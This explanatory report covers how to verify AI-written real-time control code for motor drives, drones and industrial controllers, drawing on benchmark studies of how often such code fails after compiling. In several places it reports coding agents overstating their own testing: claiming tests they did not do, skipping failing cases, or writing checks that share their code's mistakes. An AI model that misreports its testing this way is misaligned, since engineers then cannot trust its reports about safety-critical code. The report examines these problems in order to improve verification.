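# Verifying AI-written real-time control code beyond compilation and simulation

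## Real-time control code and the checks it usually gets

Real-time control code is software that measures a physical machine and corrects it at short, fixed intervals. It keeps a drone level, holds the current in an electric motor at its target and regulates the pumps and valves of a factory. Most of it is firmware, which is software stored permanently on a small processor inside the machine. The code must run on time, because a motor controller that reacts a little late can burn out its electronics even if every number it computes is right.

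Engineers now have coding agents write some of this code. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs tools such as compilers and simulators, and revises the code over many steps. The Autoware Foundation's *AI contribution policy* says that many contributors to its self-driving software use such agents daily. Compiling a program and running it in simulation take little effort, so an agent can do both to everything it writes. These checks are reassuring only to the extent that they can detect the code's faults, which depends on how a control loop works.

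### The control loop

In control engineering, the plant is the machine being controlled, such as a motor with its load or an airframe. A sensor measures some quantity in the plant. The code compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, which an actuator, such as a valve or a set of power transistors, carries out. The sensor then measures the plant's response, and the cycle repeats.

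The mathematical rule that turns measurements into commands is the control law. A very common one adds a term proportional to the present error and a term proportional to the error accumulated so far:

command = K₁ × e + K₂ × T × (sum of all e so far)

Here e is the target minus the measurement, K₁ and K₂ are constants that an engineer tunes, and T is the control period, the fixed interval at which the controller reads its sensors and updates its outputs. Either the law or the code that carries it out can be wrong while the other is right, but the law depends on the code running at the period it assumes. If the formula assumes 50 µs (millionths of a second) and the code runs every 100 µs, the accumulated-error term has half its intended strength, even though the formula was typed correctly.

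Each computation also has a deadline, often the end of the control period, after which its result is no longer useful. Jitter is the variation in when a periodic computation starts or finishes. The faster the plant changes, the shorter the period must be. *Veloxity* (Ward, Bascom and colleagues, 2026) describes drone firmware that updates its attitude control 400 times a second, a period of 2.5 ms. *Cybflight* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a 10 ms period for a heavier calculation that plans 20 steps ahead each time it runs. The longest successful run recorded took 4.55 ms, which left more than half the period free, but a longer run may be possible.

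### A motor drive as a worked example

A motor drive is the electronics that power an electric motor. In a hypothetical example with round numbers, the drive has a 24 V supply, the motor winding has an inductance of 100 µH, and the code updates the current every 50 µs. The current normally stays below 20 A, and 40 A damages the transistors.

The drive sets the motor's voltage by rapidly switching the transistors on and off and varying the share of time they spend on, a technique called pulse-width modulation. According to the engineering site Wevolver, the controller usually runs once per switching cycle or once per current-control interrupt. If the code stops updating, the transistors can keep applying whatever voltage the last command set.

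Inductance determines how fast the current then climbs. Voltage equals inductance times the rate of change of current, so, ignoring the winding's resistance and the voltage the turning motor itself generates:

rate of change = 24 V ÷ 0.0001 H = 240,000 A/s

That is 12 A per control period. If the output sticks fully on when the current is at 20 A, the current reaches 32 A one period later and passes 40 A after 83 µs, before the second period ends. At its normal limit, this drive can therefore survive one missed update but not two in a row. Even from zero, the current takes only 167 µs to reach 40 A. A real drive would usually have somewhat longer, because resistance and the motor's own voltage slow the rise when the motor is driving its load. A test that logs the current once a millisecond could miss the whole event.

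The current loop rarely works alone. Hilscher's *Software application note FOC* describes an outer loop that compares the motor's speed with its target and passes a torque target to an inner loop, which needs live readings of the currents and the rotor's position. The outer loop can run more slowly because a heavy rotor's speed changes far more slowly than the current in a winding.

Loops that run at different rates on one processor take turns through interrupts. An interrupt is a hardware signal, for instance from a timer or from the converter that digitises the current reading. When it arrives, the processor suspends its work, runs a short routine called a handler, and then resumes. In the example, the current loop is such a handler. Other interrupts can delay it, and so can ordinary code that briefly disables interrupts to protect a delicate operation. If interrupts stay disabled for 100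 µs while the output is fully on at 20 A, the transistors are destroyed.

The handler and the rest of the program exchange data through shared variables, which are memory locations both can access. Motor controllers of this kind commonly use two current targets, one for the magnetic field and one for torque. Suppose the interrupt arrives after the slower code has written a new field target but before it has written the matching torque target. The current loop then uses one new value and one old one. Each value is valid on its own, but the two were never meant to be used together. This can happen only within a window of a few processor cycles, so a bench test can run for hours without triggering it. Ward and colleagues note that the effects of unsynchronised access to shared data may appear far from the defect and depend on a particular timing, which makes them hard to reproduce.

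### What compilation establishes

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions. When it succeeds, the code follows the language's grammar, its names refer to things that exist, and its values have the required types. A completed build also shows that the program fits in the memory set aside for it.

What else the compiler checks depends on the language. Most open-source flight firmware uses C or C++, which let several parts of a program modify the same data. Rust, the newer language in which Ward and colleagues wrote their firmware, lets either one part of the program modify a value through an ordinary reference or any number of parts read it, but not both at once. The Rust compiler rejects code that breaks this rule, as well as references to memory that the program has already released.

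These are real gains, but they fall well short of ensuring correct control. Code that touches hardware directly often has to sit in blocks marked "unsafe", which a person must check. Rust also would not necessarily prevent the mismatched pair of current targets. It would force the programmer to share each value by an approved method, but the two values could still be out of step with each other. Lin and colleagues, who also use Rust, found a similar limit in their design. The compiler catches a matrix of the wrong size but misses a wrong physical unit or coordinate frame, so they verify each configuration on the vehicle.

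A program for the motor drive can compile even if it reads current in milliamps where the control law expects amps, or reverses the sign of the error so that too much current makes it command more. *EmbedGym* (2026), a test environment for coding agents, starts from the observation that firmware that compiles and loads onto the chip may still fail often on real hardware, for instance because it sets up the chip's registers incorrectly.

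Much of the risk is at the interface between the control law and the hardware. In MathWorks' *Field-Oriented Control*, driver code, which may be handwritten, calls the speed and current controllers as functions. A correct controller can still receive a current reading taken at the wrong instant in the switching cycle. Applied EE's tutorial *Field-Oriented Control* warns newcomers that the mathematics of motor control is well documented, but the timing and the synchronisation of the current readings take weeks to debug from scratch.

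### From simulation to the real machine

Running the code reveals more than compiling it, and how much more depends on which parts of the test setup are real rather than simulated. Engineers commonly distinguish five such setups.

| Test setting | What runs | Faults it can newly expose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated controller, simulated plant | The control law as a mathematical model | A law that oscillates or overshoots | The code |
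| Compiled code on a desktop computer ("software-in-the-loop") | The real source code, with a simulated plant | Slips in carrying out the law; wrong mode changes | The chip, its interrupts and its timing |
| Compiled code on the target processor | The program as built for the chip | Differences in arithmetic; excessive running time | Real electrical inputs and outputs |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real controller board, with a plant simulated in real time | Faults in interrupts, inputs, outputs and timing under load | Whatever the plant model omits |
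| The real machine | Everything | Wiring, assembly, sensor noise, unmodelled physics | Conditions that nobody tried |

An emulator, a program that imitates the chip, can replace the target processor in tests. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) uses one to run compiled firmware for a common microcontroller against simulated plants. Its tasks include stale sensor inputs and timeouts as well as normal operation. Emulation lets an agent test the actual firmware without a physical board, though the emulator's timing may not match the chip's.

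The mismatched current targets show why the order of the table matters. The fault cannot occur in the first setting, because there are no shared variables. A desktop test usually calls the speed loop and the current loop one after the other, so neither can interrupt the other. The fault becomes possible once real interrupts drive the loop, but someone still has to provoke the unlucky timing or wait for it.

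In several of these settings, Ward and colleagues compared their Rust firmware with the established C++ firmware on which they modelled it. On a desktop, they gave both programs the same 10,000 separate cases, then the same 100 sequences of 100 consecutive updates. The outputs differed by less than one part in a million of full scale. In four pairs of simulated flights with identical sensor noise, the average tracking errors were equivalent to within 1.3 cm.

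The Rust and C++ firmware behaved differently on real boards. The researchers sent 71,999 commands to each controller over three minutes and had it echo every one. The Rust firmware returned each command exactly once, within 3.4 ms. The C++ firmware missed five and sent 417 duplicates, some as much as 88 ms late. The simulated flights replace the physical link to the board with a network connection, so they could not reveal a fault in handling that link. The echo test does not establish when a command reaches the motors.

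They then flew the new firmware outdoors. It averaged 399.8 updates a second and followed its route with a typical error of 0.25 m, compared with 0.52 m in an earlier flight with the C++ version. Both errors were calculated from each autopilot's own estimate of its position, so they would not reveal a mistake in that estimate. The average rate also gives little information about the longest gap between two updates, which would matter most to the motor drive.

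The first run on a real machine can expose faults that have nothing to do with the code. In *Autonomous Drone Buildout*, DeCamp describes a drone system built with the coding agent Codex that flew in simulation before he moved it to a real airframe. When he first raised the throttle, two propellers flew off and the drone tipped over. The kill switch on his remote control was mapped incorrectly, so he had to run over and pull out the battery. After checking motor directions, propeller placement and switches one by one, he got the drone to hover. Manufacturers try to avoid such failures by bringing a machine up in stages. Texas Instruments (2024) begins the test procedure for one motor-drive design with the processor and board alone, then checks the measured signals before they can affect the output.

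Routine practice tends to stop at checks lower down the table. ArduPilot, one of the two dominant open-source autopilots for drones, documents desktop simulation, chip emulation and hardware-in-the-loop simulators. Its guidelines for AI-assisted contributions list the checks that run automatically on each proposed change: simulated flights for every type of vehicle, tests of individual functions, and builds for real boards. These checks compile the firmware for those boards but fly only the desktop version. One change proposed to ArduPilot developers in May 2026 had ticks beside automated tests and manual testing, but none beside "Tested on hardware". *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Embedded Systems Programming in Microcontroller-Driven IoT Applications* (2026) points out that physical tests need a person to connect components and interpret readings that vary with the parts and the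 surroundings. A volunteer project cannot do that for every change.

The other dominant autopilot, PX4, at least requires contributors to state exactly which tests they ran, whether in simulation, on the bench or in flight. Its *AI Coding Assistants* policy also forbids them to pass on an AI tool's account of tests that nobody performed.

Some control code is not even simulated before it is accepted. *AI-Assisted Programming of Electric Motor Control Systems* (Carigiet, 2026) presents a tool that turns plain-language descriptions into C code for motor-control hardware, for users who cannot program it themselves. The tool first compiles the code, then uses a language model to compare it with the user's request. Neither check runs the program, so neither can detect a late update.

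### What coding agents have written so far

AI control can mean that an agent writes a program, which then runs on the machine without the model, or that a language model steers the machine live. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) is an example of live steering. *Dev let Claude fly a $100 sensorless drone with no floor plan* (Downing, 2026) gives the model's thinking time as 5.6 seconds per step. The motor drive would need 112,000 updates in that time.

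Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, found that live models keep time poorly. When told to hold a drone in place for about ten seconds, the models came within two seconds of that duration in 26 of 110 trials. The drones stayed up because a conventional autopilot was stabilising them hundreds of times a second. A finished program can run at that speed. A tester can also examine exactly what will run beforehand, which is not possible with a live model.

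Since 2025, complete AI-written programs have moved closer to direct motor control. In August 2025, Burke had AI models write a complete command station for a drone (*Robot builds a robot's brain*, 2025). It was about 10,000 lines long and took roughly 100 hours of human effort. He estimated that a comparable station, built mostly by students, took about 2,000 hours. The program ran on a small computer aboard the drone and served a web page from which a pilot could order a take-off, pick a destination on a map or call the aircraft home. The drone flew using the program after some failures, including a take-off command that did nothing.

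But ArduPilot, running on a separate processor, balanced the aircraft, not Burke's program. Burke judged that AI at the time could not write firmware of that kind, which runs to about a million lines. He flew over an empty field with a manual remote control as a backup, and called testing AI-generated code an open problem.

Fourteen months later, Ward and colleagues reported firmware of the kind that Burke had left alone, though far smaller than ArduPilot. People led the development, used generative AI tools for some of it, and reviewed all the generated code. This is good evidence that AI-assisted code can close a fast control loop on a real aircraft. It is weaker evidence about what an agent can do alone, because the paper does not give the AI tools' share of the code, and the team could compare against a working C++ version at every step, a reference that someone asking an agent for a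 new motor controller usually lacks.

Agents can also now run code on real boards without a person's help. To avoid copying error logs back and forth, an engineer at the drone maker Bitcraze built a tool that lets an agent load firmware onto a small drone, restart it and read its output. In Bitcraze's *Embedded development with AI agents*, the agent uses the tool to add a readout of free memory and confirm that it appears. This is a much simpler change than rewriting the flight controller, but the agent checked it on the actual hardware.

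Results are stronger, though still uneven, for higher-level code that decides where a drone should go. Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, run with Andon Labs, asked models to write software that makes a drone find and follow a person indoors. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat a baseline built by people working with coding agents on four of five sub-tasks in at least one of ten simulated runs, and on three on average. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline did. It also flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway, because errors in its map of the office had carried over into its navigation.

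Comsysto Reply's *Post-Qualification Contribution* describes how two developers spent six weeks of spare time having agents build a controller for a simulated robot arm that plugs in fibre-optic connectors. They finished 65th of 160 in a competition. Changes that looked promising in isolation often stopped helping once the full loop was running again. The pair regularly had more ideas than they could test, because they shared one rented computer and each full trial took a long time. They concluded that the effort needed for implementation is falling faster than the effort needed for validation. All their trials were simulated. On a real arm, someone would also have had to reset the board and replace whatever broke in each trial.

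## How often AI-written control code fails after it compiles

Four studies published in late 2026 measured how often AI-written control programs misbehave. In each, researchers gave language models written descriptions of control tasks, ran the resulting programs and judged their behaviour with tests that the models could not see. *EmbedGym* and *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* cover firmware for small processors. The other two cover programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run conveyors, pumps and grippers. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares generated PLC programs with reference programs. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects the generated programs to a simulated plant.

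| Study | Tasks | Source of the code | What counted as a failure | Failure rate after compiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 301 PLC tasks | Eight models, each used in four ways | Any output that differs from the reference program's | 14.2% of programs |
| *EmbedGym* | 598 firmware tasks | Eight models working as agents, with compiler messages only | Any wrong hardware state at a checked moment | 19.9% of programs |
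| Kim and colleagues | 100 PLC tasks under 473 conditions | GPT-5.5 in two workflows that compile the code | An unfinished job or a broken safety rule | 40% and 44% of test runs |
| *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* | Five firmware tasks | Seven models working as agents | Any broken requirement | No separate figure; 57% of all 420 runs failed |

The failure rates differ partly because some tasks are harder than others. Reading a light sensor correctly is easier than coordinating several machines that share a track, so none of these figures is a general failure rate for AI-written code. The results on which faults remain after compilation, and what it takes to find them, are more useful.

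### What running the code adds

EmbedGym runs each compiled program in an emulator connected to simulated sensors, buttons, displays and circuits. A hidden test changes the inputs at scheduled times and checks how the hardware responds. For example, a test might set a temperature sensor to 31 °C at the start, press a button after one second, and check at two seconds that a display reads 31 and an alarm light is on. A program passes only if it satisfies every check.

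Eight models attempted all 598 tasks at three levels of feedback. At the first level, the agent received only the compiler's messages. It produced a program that built in 99.7% of 4,784 attempts, but 19.9% of those programs then failed the hidden tests. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the worst. It also depended on the software the firmware was built on. Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, needs much more explicit hardware configuration than the beginner-friendly Arduino framework, and two of the weaker models failed 73% of their Zephyr tasks.

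At the second level, the agent could also run its program and read the serial log, the text that firmware prints over a cable for its developer. The overall pass rate rose only from 79.9% to 80.8%, because 7.1% of attempts went from failing to passing while 6.1% went the other way. The paper attributes the losses to misleading logs. But the agents made a new attempt at each level, so chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions.

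In one of the tasks, the log looked right even though the code was wrong. The firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and visible light every second and report both readings. The agent set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered its ultraviolet mode and the ultraviolet reading was always zero. A working sensor indoors would also report zero ultraviolet light, so the log gave the agent no sign of the error.

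At the third level, the agent could change the inputs and inspect the hardware while the program ran. In the same task, it set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500, but the program still reported zero. The agent then found the wrong bit and corrected it. Across all tasks, the pass rate at this level was 89.1%.

Control over the inputs helped most where a program's behaviour depended on a changing input. Among tasks with analog sensors, which report a quantity as a voltage, 29% of the attempts that had failed with compiler messages alone passed once the agent had logs, and 83% passed once it had control over the inputs. For network tasks, the rate rose only from 21% to 27%, because exchanging messages with a server already produces informative logs. Extra steps helped less without this access. Over the 30 steps after an agent's first successful build, the pass rate rose by 4.5 percentage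 points with compiler messages, 9.5 with logs and 18.2 with control over the inputs.

Even at the third level, 501 attempts failed for reasons other than the test setup. The agent had run its program with changing inputs in 96.8% of them, so lack of testing was rarely the problem. In 43.1%, the agent overlooked a bug already visible in its own test output. In 34.9%, it tried only normal inputs and never the case that failed. Another 18.8% reached the limit of 100 steps or one dollar per attempt. An agent's report that it tested its code is therefore weak evidence that the code works. A reviewer also needs to know which inputs the agent tried and whether the recorded outputs were right.

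The other firmware benchmark, which emulates a microcontroller called the ESP32, helps to separate finding a fault from repairing it. Its easiest task is to keep the level in a tank between two limits. The hardest is to take a filter tank through filtering, settling and draining, and to restart the filtering if the water turns cloudy again. Seven models attempted each task three times in each of four settings:

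- The agent submits one program, without test tools.
- The agent can build, run and test its program, then submits once.
- The agent can resubmit, and learns after each attempt only whether it passed.
- The agent can resubmit, and receives details of the hidden checks that failed.

In total, the seven models passed 37 of 105 runs in the first setting and 39 in the second, where they tested their own code. They passed 48 with a pass-or-fail verdict and 56 with detailed feedback. Their own testing added almost nothing, but many of the models could repair a fault once someone pointed it out. Part of the later gain must come from the extra attempts and from feedback that described the same tests that decided the result.

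Each model had only 15 runs per setting, and the researchers calculated that a comparison between two groups of that size could easily miss a difference of less than about 44 percentage points. The pattern also comes mainly from the weaker models. One mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen went from 4 passes in the first setting to 10 in the last, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the group, passed 13 to 15 runs in every setting.

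The tank task shows how an agent's own tests can fall short. The pump must start when the level drops below 30 and stop when it rises above 80. Between those levels, it must keep its current state. If the agent tests only levels of 20 and 90, a program that switches the pump off whenever the level rises past 30 will still pass.

### Faults that disappear before the test ends

A test with good inputs is still inadequate if it checks the outputs at the wrong moments. Chen and colleagues studied this problem with PLC programs, which run in repeated scans. In each scan, the controller reads its inputs, runs the program and updates its outputs, so the time between scans serves as the control period.

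The researchers collected 301 existing programs, many from public code repositories, and wrote a description of each for the models to work from. Two PLC engineers reviewed the descriptions. A test harness then ran every generated program alongside the original on the same inputs and compared all their outputs after every scan. The tests used 684 input sequences, totalling 61,424 scans.

Of 9,632 generated programs, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly throughout, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. When the models wrote each program from a single request, about 4% of compiled programs failed if the original program had at most 20 lines, compared with 33% if it had more than 80.

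Even with stronger models, programs compiled more often than they worked. From a single request, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote programs that compiled 96.7% of the time and worked 84.4% of the time, a gap of 12.3 percentage points. For the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 69.1% and 58.5%, a gap of 10.6 points.

One of the failures involves a shift register, a row of memory cells. On each signal, every stored bit moves one cell along and a new bit enters the first cell. A correct program starts at the far end, copying the third cell into the fourth, the second into the third and the first into the second, and then puts the new bit in the first cell. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the same assignments in the opposite order. Its program put the new bit in the first cell and then copied it from cell to cell, filling all four in a single scan.

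| Scan | Instruction | Correct outputs | Faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set all cells to 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset all cells to 0 | 0000 | 0000 |

If each cell opened a valve, three valves would be closed for two scans when they should be open. The program compiles and finishes with the right outputs, so it passes a test that checks only the last scan, and also one that checks scans 5, 10 and the last. A test that happens to check scans 7 and 12 catches the fault.

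To find out how common such faults are, the researchers took 157 failures by five of the models and counted how many they would have missed by checking less often. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98. Checking the first, the last and every fifth scan in between would have missed 34, and the number varied from 19 to 44 depending on where the count started. Even checking every second scan would have missed 11. In 144 of the failures, the outputs went wrong but matched again later in the same test.

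Many of these faults are brief. In another example, a program controls a light with a motion sensor and a timer. It runs the timer before passing it the latest sensor reading, so the light comes on one scan late. Nobody would notice this in a corridor, but the motor drive described earlier has little margin for a late update. A log taken once a millisecond would record only one in twenty of the drive's updates.

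The researchers also tried to improve the programs by generating five candidates, repairing compilation errors and choosing between the candidates using tests the model wrote beforehand. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3% but used about nine times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write). The share that compiled also rose, so the gap between the shares of compiling and correct programs was still 11.6 percentage points.

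### When the program has to wait for the plant

Chen and colleagues fixed every input in advance, so a program's commands had no effect on later sensor readings. On a real machine, commands do affect those readings, after a delay. Kim and colleagues describe a program that commands a gripper to close on a workpiece, waits for a fixed interval and then raises the lift without checking that the gripper is holding anything. If the gripper is slower than usual, though still within its specified range, the lift goes up without the workpiece, even though the commands were in the right order.

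To expose such faults, the researchers connected each program to a simulated plant that responds to its commands and returns new sensor readings at every scan. They based their 100 tasks on patterns in 2,201 industrial project files and related documents, and four practitioners reviewed the descriptions. Each task runs under several conditions, such as different starting positions or response times, which gives 473 test cases. The researchers scored completion and safety separately, so a program can finish the job and still break a safety rule, for example by sending conflicting commands or moving a part into a forbidden area.

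The easy tasks involve a single function, such as gripping one product. The medium tasks combine several functions in one job, and the hard ones involve independent jobs that share equipment or space. GPT-5.5 wrote each program in one attempt, without running it, and completed 84.0% of easy cases, 84.1% of medium cases and 24.5% of hard ones. Shared equipment may not be the only reason for the drop, since the hard motion-control tasks also average 128 input and output signals, compared with about nine for the easy ones.

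On those hard motion-control tasks, GPT-5.5's code broke at least one safety rule in 65% of the cases that ran. Across all tasks, code from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a safety rule in 71 of the 758 cases it completed, and GPT-5.5's code did so in 16 of 889. A test that checks only whether the job was finished would accept the unsafe runs among these completed cases.

Nearly three-quarters of the unsuccessful or unsafe runs did not reach a valid completion by the deadline. Most of these programs were probably stuck rather than slow, because only 45 of 2,429 such runs succeeded when the researchers doubled the time allowed to finish.

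The ESP32 benchmark includes a simpler example of a program that must account for how its plant behaves. A heater has to switch on below 47 °C and off above 52 °C. The chamber responds slowly, so a program that applies both thresholds correctly can still let the temperature exceed the hard limit of 56 °C. To prevent this, the program must switch the heater off earlier if the temperature is already rising past 50 °C. In another task, which involves filling and heating a tank, GPT-5.4-mini consistently wrote code that passed its logic tests but failed when connected to the simulated plant.

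Kim and colleagues also tested whether more elaborate ways of generating code would help. They adapted four published workflows that add steps such as planning, looking up examples, compiling, checking and repairing, and ran all four with GPT-5.5. The workflows completed between 52.9% and 63.0% of cases, compared with 61.1% for a single direct request, and none of the differences was statistically clear. On a sample of 18 tasks, the workflows typically used about 3 to 46 times as many tokens as the direct request.

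In the two workflows with a recorded compiler result for the final program, 179 of 452 and 208 of 469 cases with compiled programs ended in an unfinished job, a safety violation or both. Formal verification, which examines a program's possible behaviour mathematically, ran out of time on 63 of 100 tasks in one of the two workflows that use it and 69 of 100 in the other. Completed checks could also be wrong. In one case, the code and its checks contained the same mistake about a sensor.

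The researchers had to rebuild parts of the workflows and limit their budgets, so the original workflows might do better. But Chen and colleagues got a similar result with their own versions of three of the workflows. The best version gained 1.7 percentage points over a direct request, which was within the margin of error.

### The types of fault

The results suggest six types of fault that a compiler does not catch. The last column of this table shows what each might look like in the motor drive.

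| Fault type | Example from the studies | Equivalent in the motor drive |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware interface | A wrong control bit keeps a sensor out of its ultraviolet mode | The output pin has reversed polarity, so "off" turns a transistor on |
| Order within a cycle | A timer runs before it receives the latest input | The code computes each command from the previous period's current |
| Arithmetic and limits | A threshold comparison points the wrong way | The overcurrent check ignores negative currents |
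| Memory between cycles | A pump does not stay in its previous state between two limits | The accumulated error survives a restart and causes a jolt |
| Assumptions about the plant | A lift rises after a fixed wait, whether or not the gripper has closed | The code leaves its start-up mode after a fixed time, even if the rotor has not moved |
| Safety rules | A program sends two conflicting commands | The code enables the output while a fault signal is active |

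Chen and colleagues classified 157 failures. Of these, 68 involved outputs updated wrongly or steps in the wrong order. Another 51 involved memory of earlier scans, including resets, starting values and the detection of a signal's change, and 35 involved arithmetic or limits. The remaining three were small numerical differences. A second reviewer independently classified 40 of the failures and agreed on 33.

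EmbedGym examines 309 attempts that failed when the agent had only compiler messages and succeeded once it could control the inputs. Changing the inputs exposed reversed thresholds or pin polarity in 33.0% of them, and faults in the code that communicates with a device, such as wrong register addresses or scaling formulas, in 27.2%. The mix may differ among faults that agents could not repair, since these attempts include only faults they did repair.

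Memory faults also appear outside these four studies. *RealEmbedBench* (2026) tested six models on 5,142 samples from 15 open-source projects. Some tasks involve state machines, which are programs that move between defined modes such as "idle", "starting" and "running". The models were better at understanding a state machine's structure than at implementing it faithfully.

The table does not include three serious faults: a computation that overruns its deadline, an interrupt that arrives between two related writes, and a control law that makes the plant oscillate. The tests could miss these faults, so the table does not show how often models produce them. In both PLC studies, the simulated clock advances by exactly one scan however long the program takes to run, so an overrun cannot appear. The ESP32 benchmark sends sensor readings as text messages, and the time limits in its tasks are hundreds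 of milliseconds or more. EmbedGym emulates the processor in detail, but its hidden tests contain fewer than five checks per task on average. Those checks would very likely miss the mismatched pair of current targets in the motor drive, which can occur only within a few processor cycles.

### How far the failure rates apply

Every rate in these studies comes from a simulated machine. EmbedGym's results matched those from physical boards for 59 of 60 sampled programs, but those boards were connected to devices such as keypads, displays and small sensors. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plants with measurements from real equipment. Their model also leaves out contact forces and bending, so a program that passes could still drop a slippery part.

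The tasks are also slow by the standards of power electronics. Kim and colleagues' printed example uses a 10 ms scan, 200 times as long as the motor drive's control period. Only 25 of EmbedGym's 117 distinct task designs concern motion or actuators. The failure rate for motor-drive firmware could be higher or lower than any of the figures above.

No research group had engineers do the same tasks under the same conditions. The studies therefore show that AI-written control code fails too often to accept just because it compiles, but not whether it fails more often than code written by people. It is also uncertain how well benchmark scores predict how useful an agent is to a working engineer. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two days in which developers at a company used agents for their own tasks. The study found that the developers did not benefit, although the researchers'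 earlier work had shown that a language model could perform key steps of those tasks.

The averages probably overstate how often the best current agents fail at simple firmware. Several of the models tested are small or old, and none of the four groups tested Claude Fable 5, which did best in Anthropic's drone experiments. On EmbedGym, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 98.2% of tasks when it could control the inputs, well above the average of 89.1%. For work that involves several machines, the best evidence here is GPT-5.5's result of 24.5% on the hard PLC tasks, which it attempted without being able to run its code. Kim and colleagues did not test GPT-6.1 Sol or let any model use the simulated plant to find and repair its mistakes.

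## Writing requirements and tests separately from the code

In the four failure studies, researchers supplied the hidden tests that exposed the faults. An engineer who asks an agent for a new motor controller usually has no such tests. Someone must first decide exactly what the drive has to do, in amps and microseconds, and then write tests for it. If the agent that writes the code also makes those decisions, it can build the same misunderstanding of the machine into both the code and the tests.

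### From a harmful outcome to a number

In a hazard analysis, an engineer lists the outcomes to prevent, works backwards to the commands that could cause them, and chooses a safe state, which is a condition the machine can enter to avoid harm. Numerical limits make sense only after these steps. For the motor drive, the harmful outcomes include burnt-out transistors, a motor that starts while someone is touching it, and a load that falls because the motor stops holding it.

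The code can cause all three through two commands, one that sets the applied voltage and one that turns the output on or off. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a common hazard analysis method, covers four ways a command can cause harm.

| How the command does harm | Example in the motor drive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | No switch-off command follows an over-current | The transistors burn out |
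| It comes when it should not | The output turns on during maintenance | The motor injures someone |
| It comes at the wrong time | The switch-off command arrives 100 µs late | The transistors burn out |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The output turns back on straight after an over-current | The current climbs again |

Having all the transistors off is a safe state for a fan or a conveyor. A hoist also needs a mechanical brake, because without one the load would fall when the transistors turn off. A drone in flight has no safe state of this kind.

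The numbers for the over-current rule follow from the drive's physics. The current normally stays below 20 A, so a trip level of 25 A leaves some room for measurement noise. With the output stuck fully on, the current rises by 0.24 A every microsecond and takes 62.5 µs to go from 25 A to 40 A, where damage begins. If the transistors switch off within 40 µs, the current peaks at 34.6 A. The remaining margin is needed because a winding's inductance can fall at high current. At 70 µH instead of 100 µH, the peak would be 38.7 A.

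This calculation exposes a design problem before anyone writes any code. The current loop reads its sensor every 50 µs, so it can detect an over-current up to 50 µs late. No version of that loop can guarantee a switch-off within 40 µs. The drive needs faster readings or a comparator, a small circuit that switches the transistors off directly when the current passes a set level.

Sensor failures need rules too. When readings are missing, the system has to respond within 83 µs, the time the current takes to climb from 20 A to 40 A. A separate timer has to enforce this rule because the handler cannot report a fault once it has stopped running.

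| Question | Requirement for the motor drive |
|---|---|
| What counts as over-current? | More than 25 A in the winding, in either direction |
| How fast must the drive react? | All transistors are off within 40 µs |
| What happens next? | They stay off for at least 100 ms |
| What if a reading is stale? | After 60 µs without a new reading, all transistors are off within another 10 µs |
| What if a reading is implausible? | A value at either end of the sensor's range counts as missing |
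| What useful work must the drive do? | After a change of target from 0 to 10 A, the current settles within 0.5 A of the target in 1 ms |

The last row matters because a drive that never turns on would satisfy all the others. The rules on sensor readings don't catch a sensor frozen at a plausible value, because it keeps delivering fresh readings. If the drive measures the current in all three windings of a typical three-phase motor, the code can check for this fault by confirming that the currents add up to roughly zero.

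### One English sentence, two formulas

In conversation, an engineer might shorten the over-current rule to "cut the drive soon after over-current". Signal temporal logic is a notation for making such sentences exact. It describes how measured quantities may change over time. With times in microseconds, one version of the sentence is:

G ( |i| > 25 → F[0, 40] off )

- i is the current in the winding, in amps, and |i| is its size regardless of direction.
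- "off" is true whenever all the transistors are off.
- The arrow means "if … then".
- F[0, 40] means "at some moment between 0 and 40 µs from now".
- G means "at every moment".

In words, whenever the current exceeds 25 A, there is a moment within the next 40 µs when the transistors are off. That is a fair reading of the English, but the engineer probably meant that the drive should also stay off:

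G ( |i| > 25 → G[40, 100000] off )

Here the second G has a time window, so it means "at every moment from 40 µs to 100 ms from now".

The same recording can satisfy one formula and violate the other. Suppose the comparator takes 30 µs to switch the output off, and a bug in the current loop clears the trip and turns the output back on at the start of each 50 µs control period. The comparator then needs another 30 µs to switch it off again. While the transistors are off, the winding's current flows back into the supply and falls about as fast as it rose.

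| Time since the current passed 25 A | Output | Current |
|---|---|---|
| 0 µs | On | 25.0 A |
| 30 µs | Switches off | 32.2 A |
| 50 µs | Switches on | 27.4 A |
| 80 µs | Switches off | 34.6 A |
| 100 µs | Switches on | 29.8 A |
| 130 µs | Switches off | 37.0 A |
| 150 µs | Switches on | 32.2 A |
| 180 µs | Switches off | 39.4 A |
| 200 µs | Switches on | 34.6 A |
| 222.5 µs | Still on | 40.0 A |

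The formula with F holds throughout, even as the current reaches 40 A and the transistors fail, because the output is never on for more than 30 µs at a time. The formula that requires the output to stay off fails at 50 µs, when the output first comes back on.

The drive would satisfy even the better formula if the log had entries only at 30, 80, 130 and 180 µs, when the output is off.

Signal temporal logic can also measure how close a recording came to breaking a rule. For the rule that the current stays below 40 A, the margin is the smallest value of 40 − |i|. If the test above had ended at 200 µs, the drive would have passed that rule with a margin of only 0.6 A, which should worry the tester but would not show in a plain "pass". Engineers can later use the same formulas to build a monitor for the running machine.

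### When the code and its checks share a mistake

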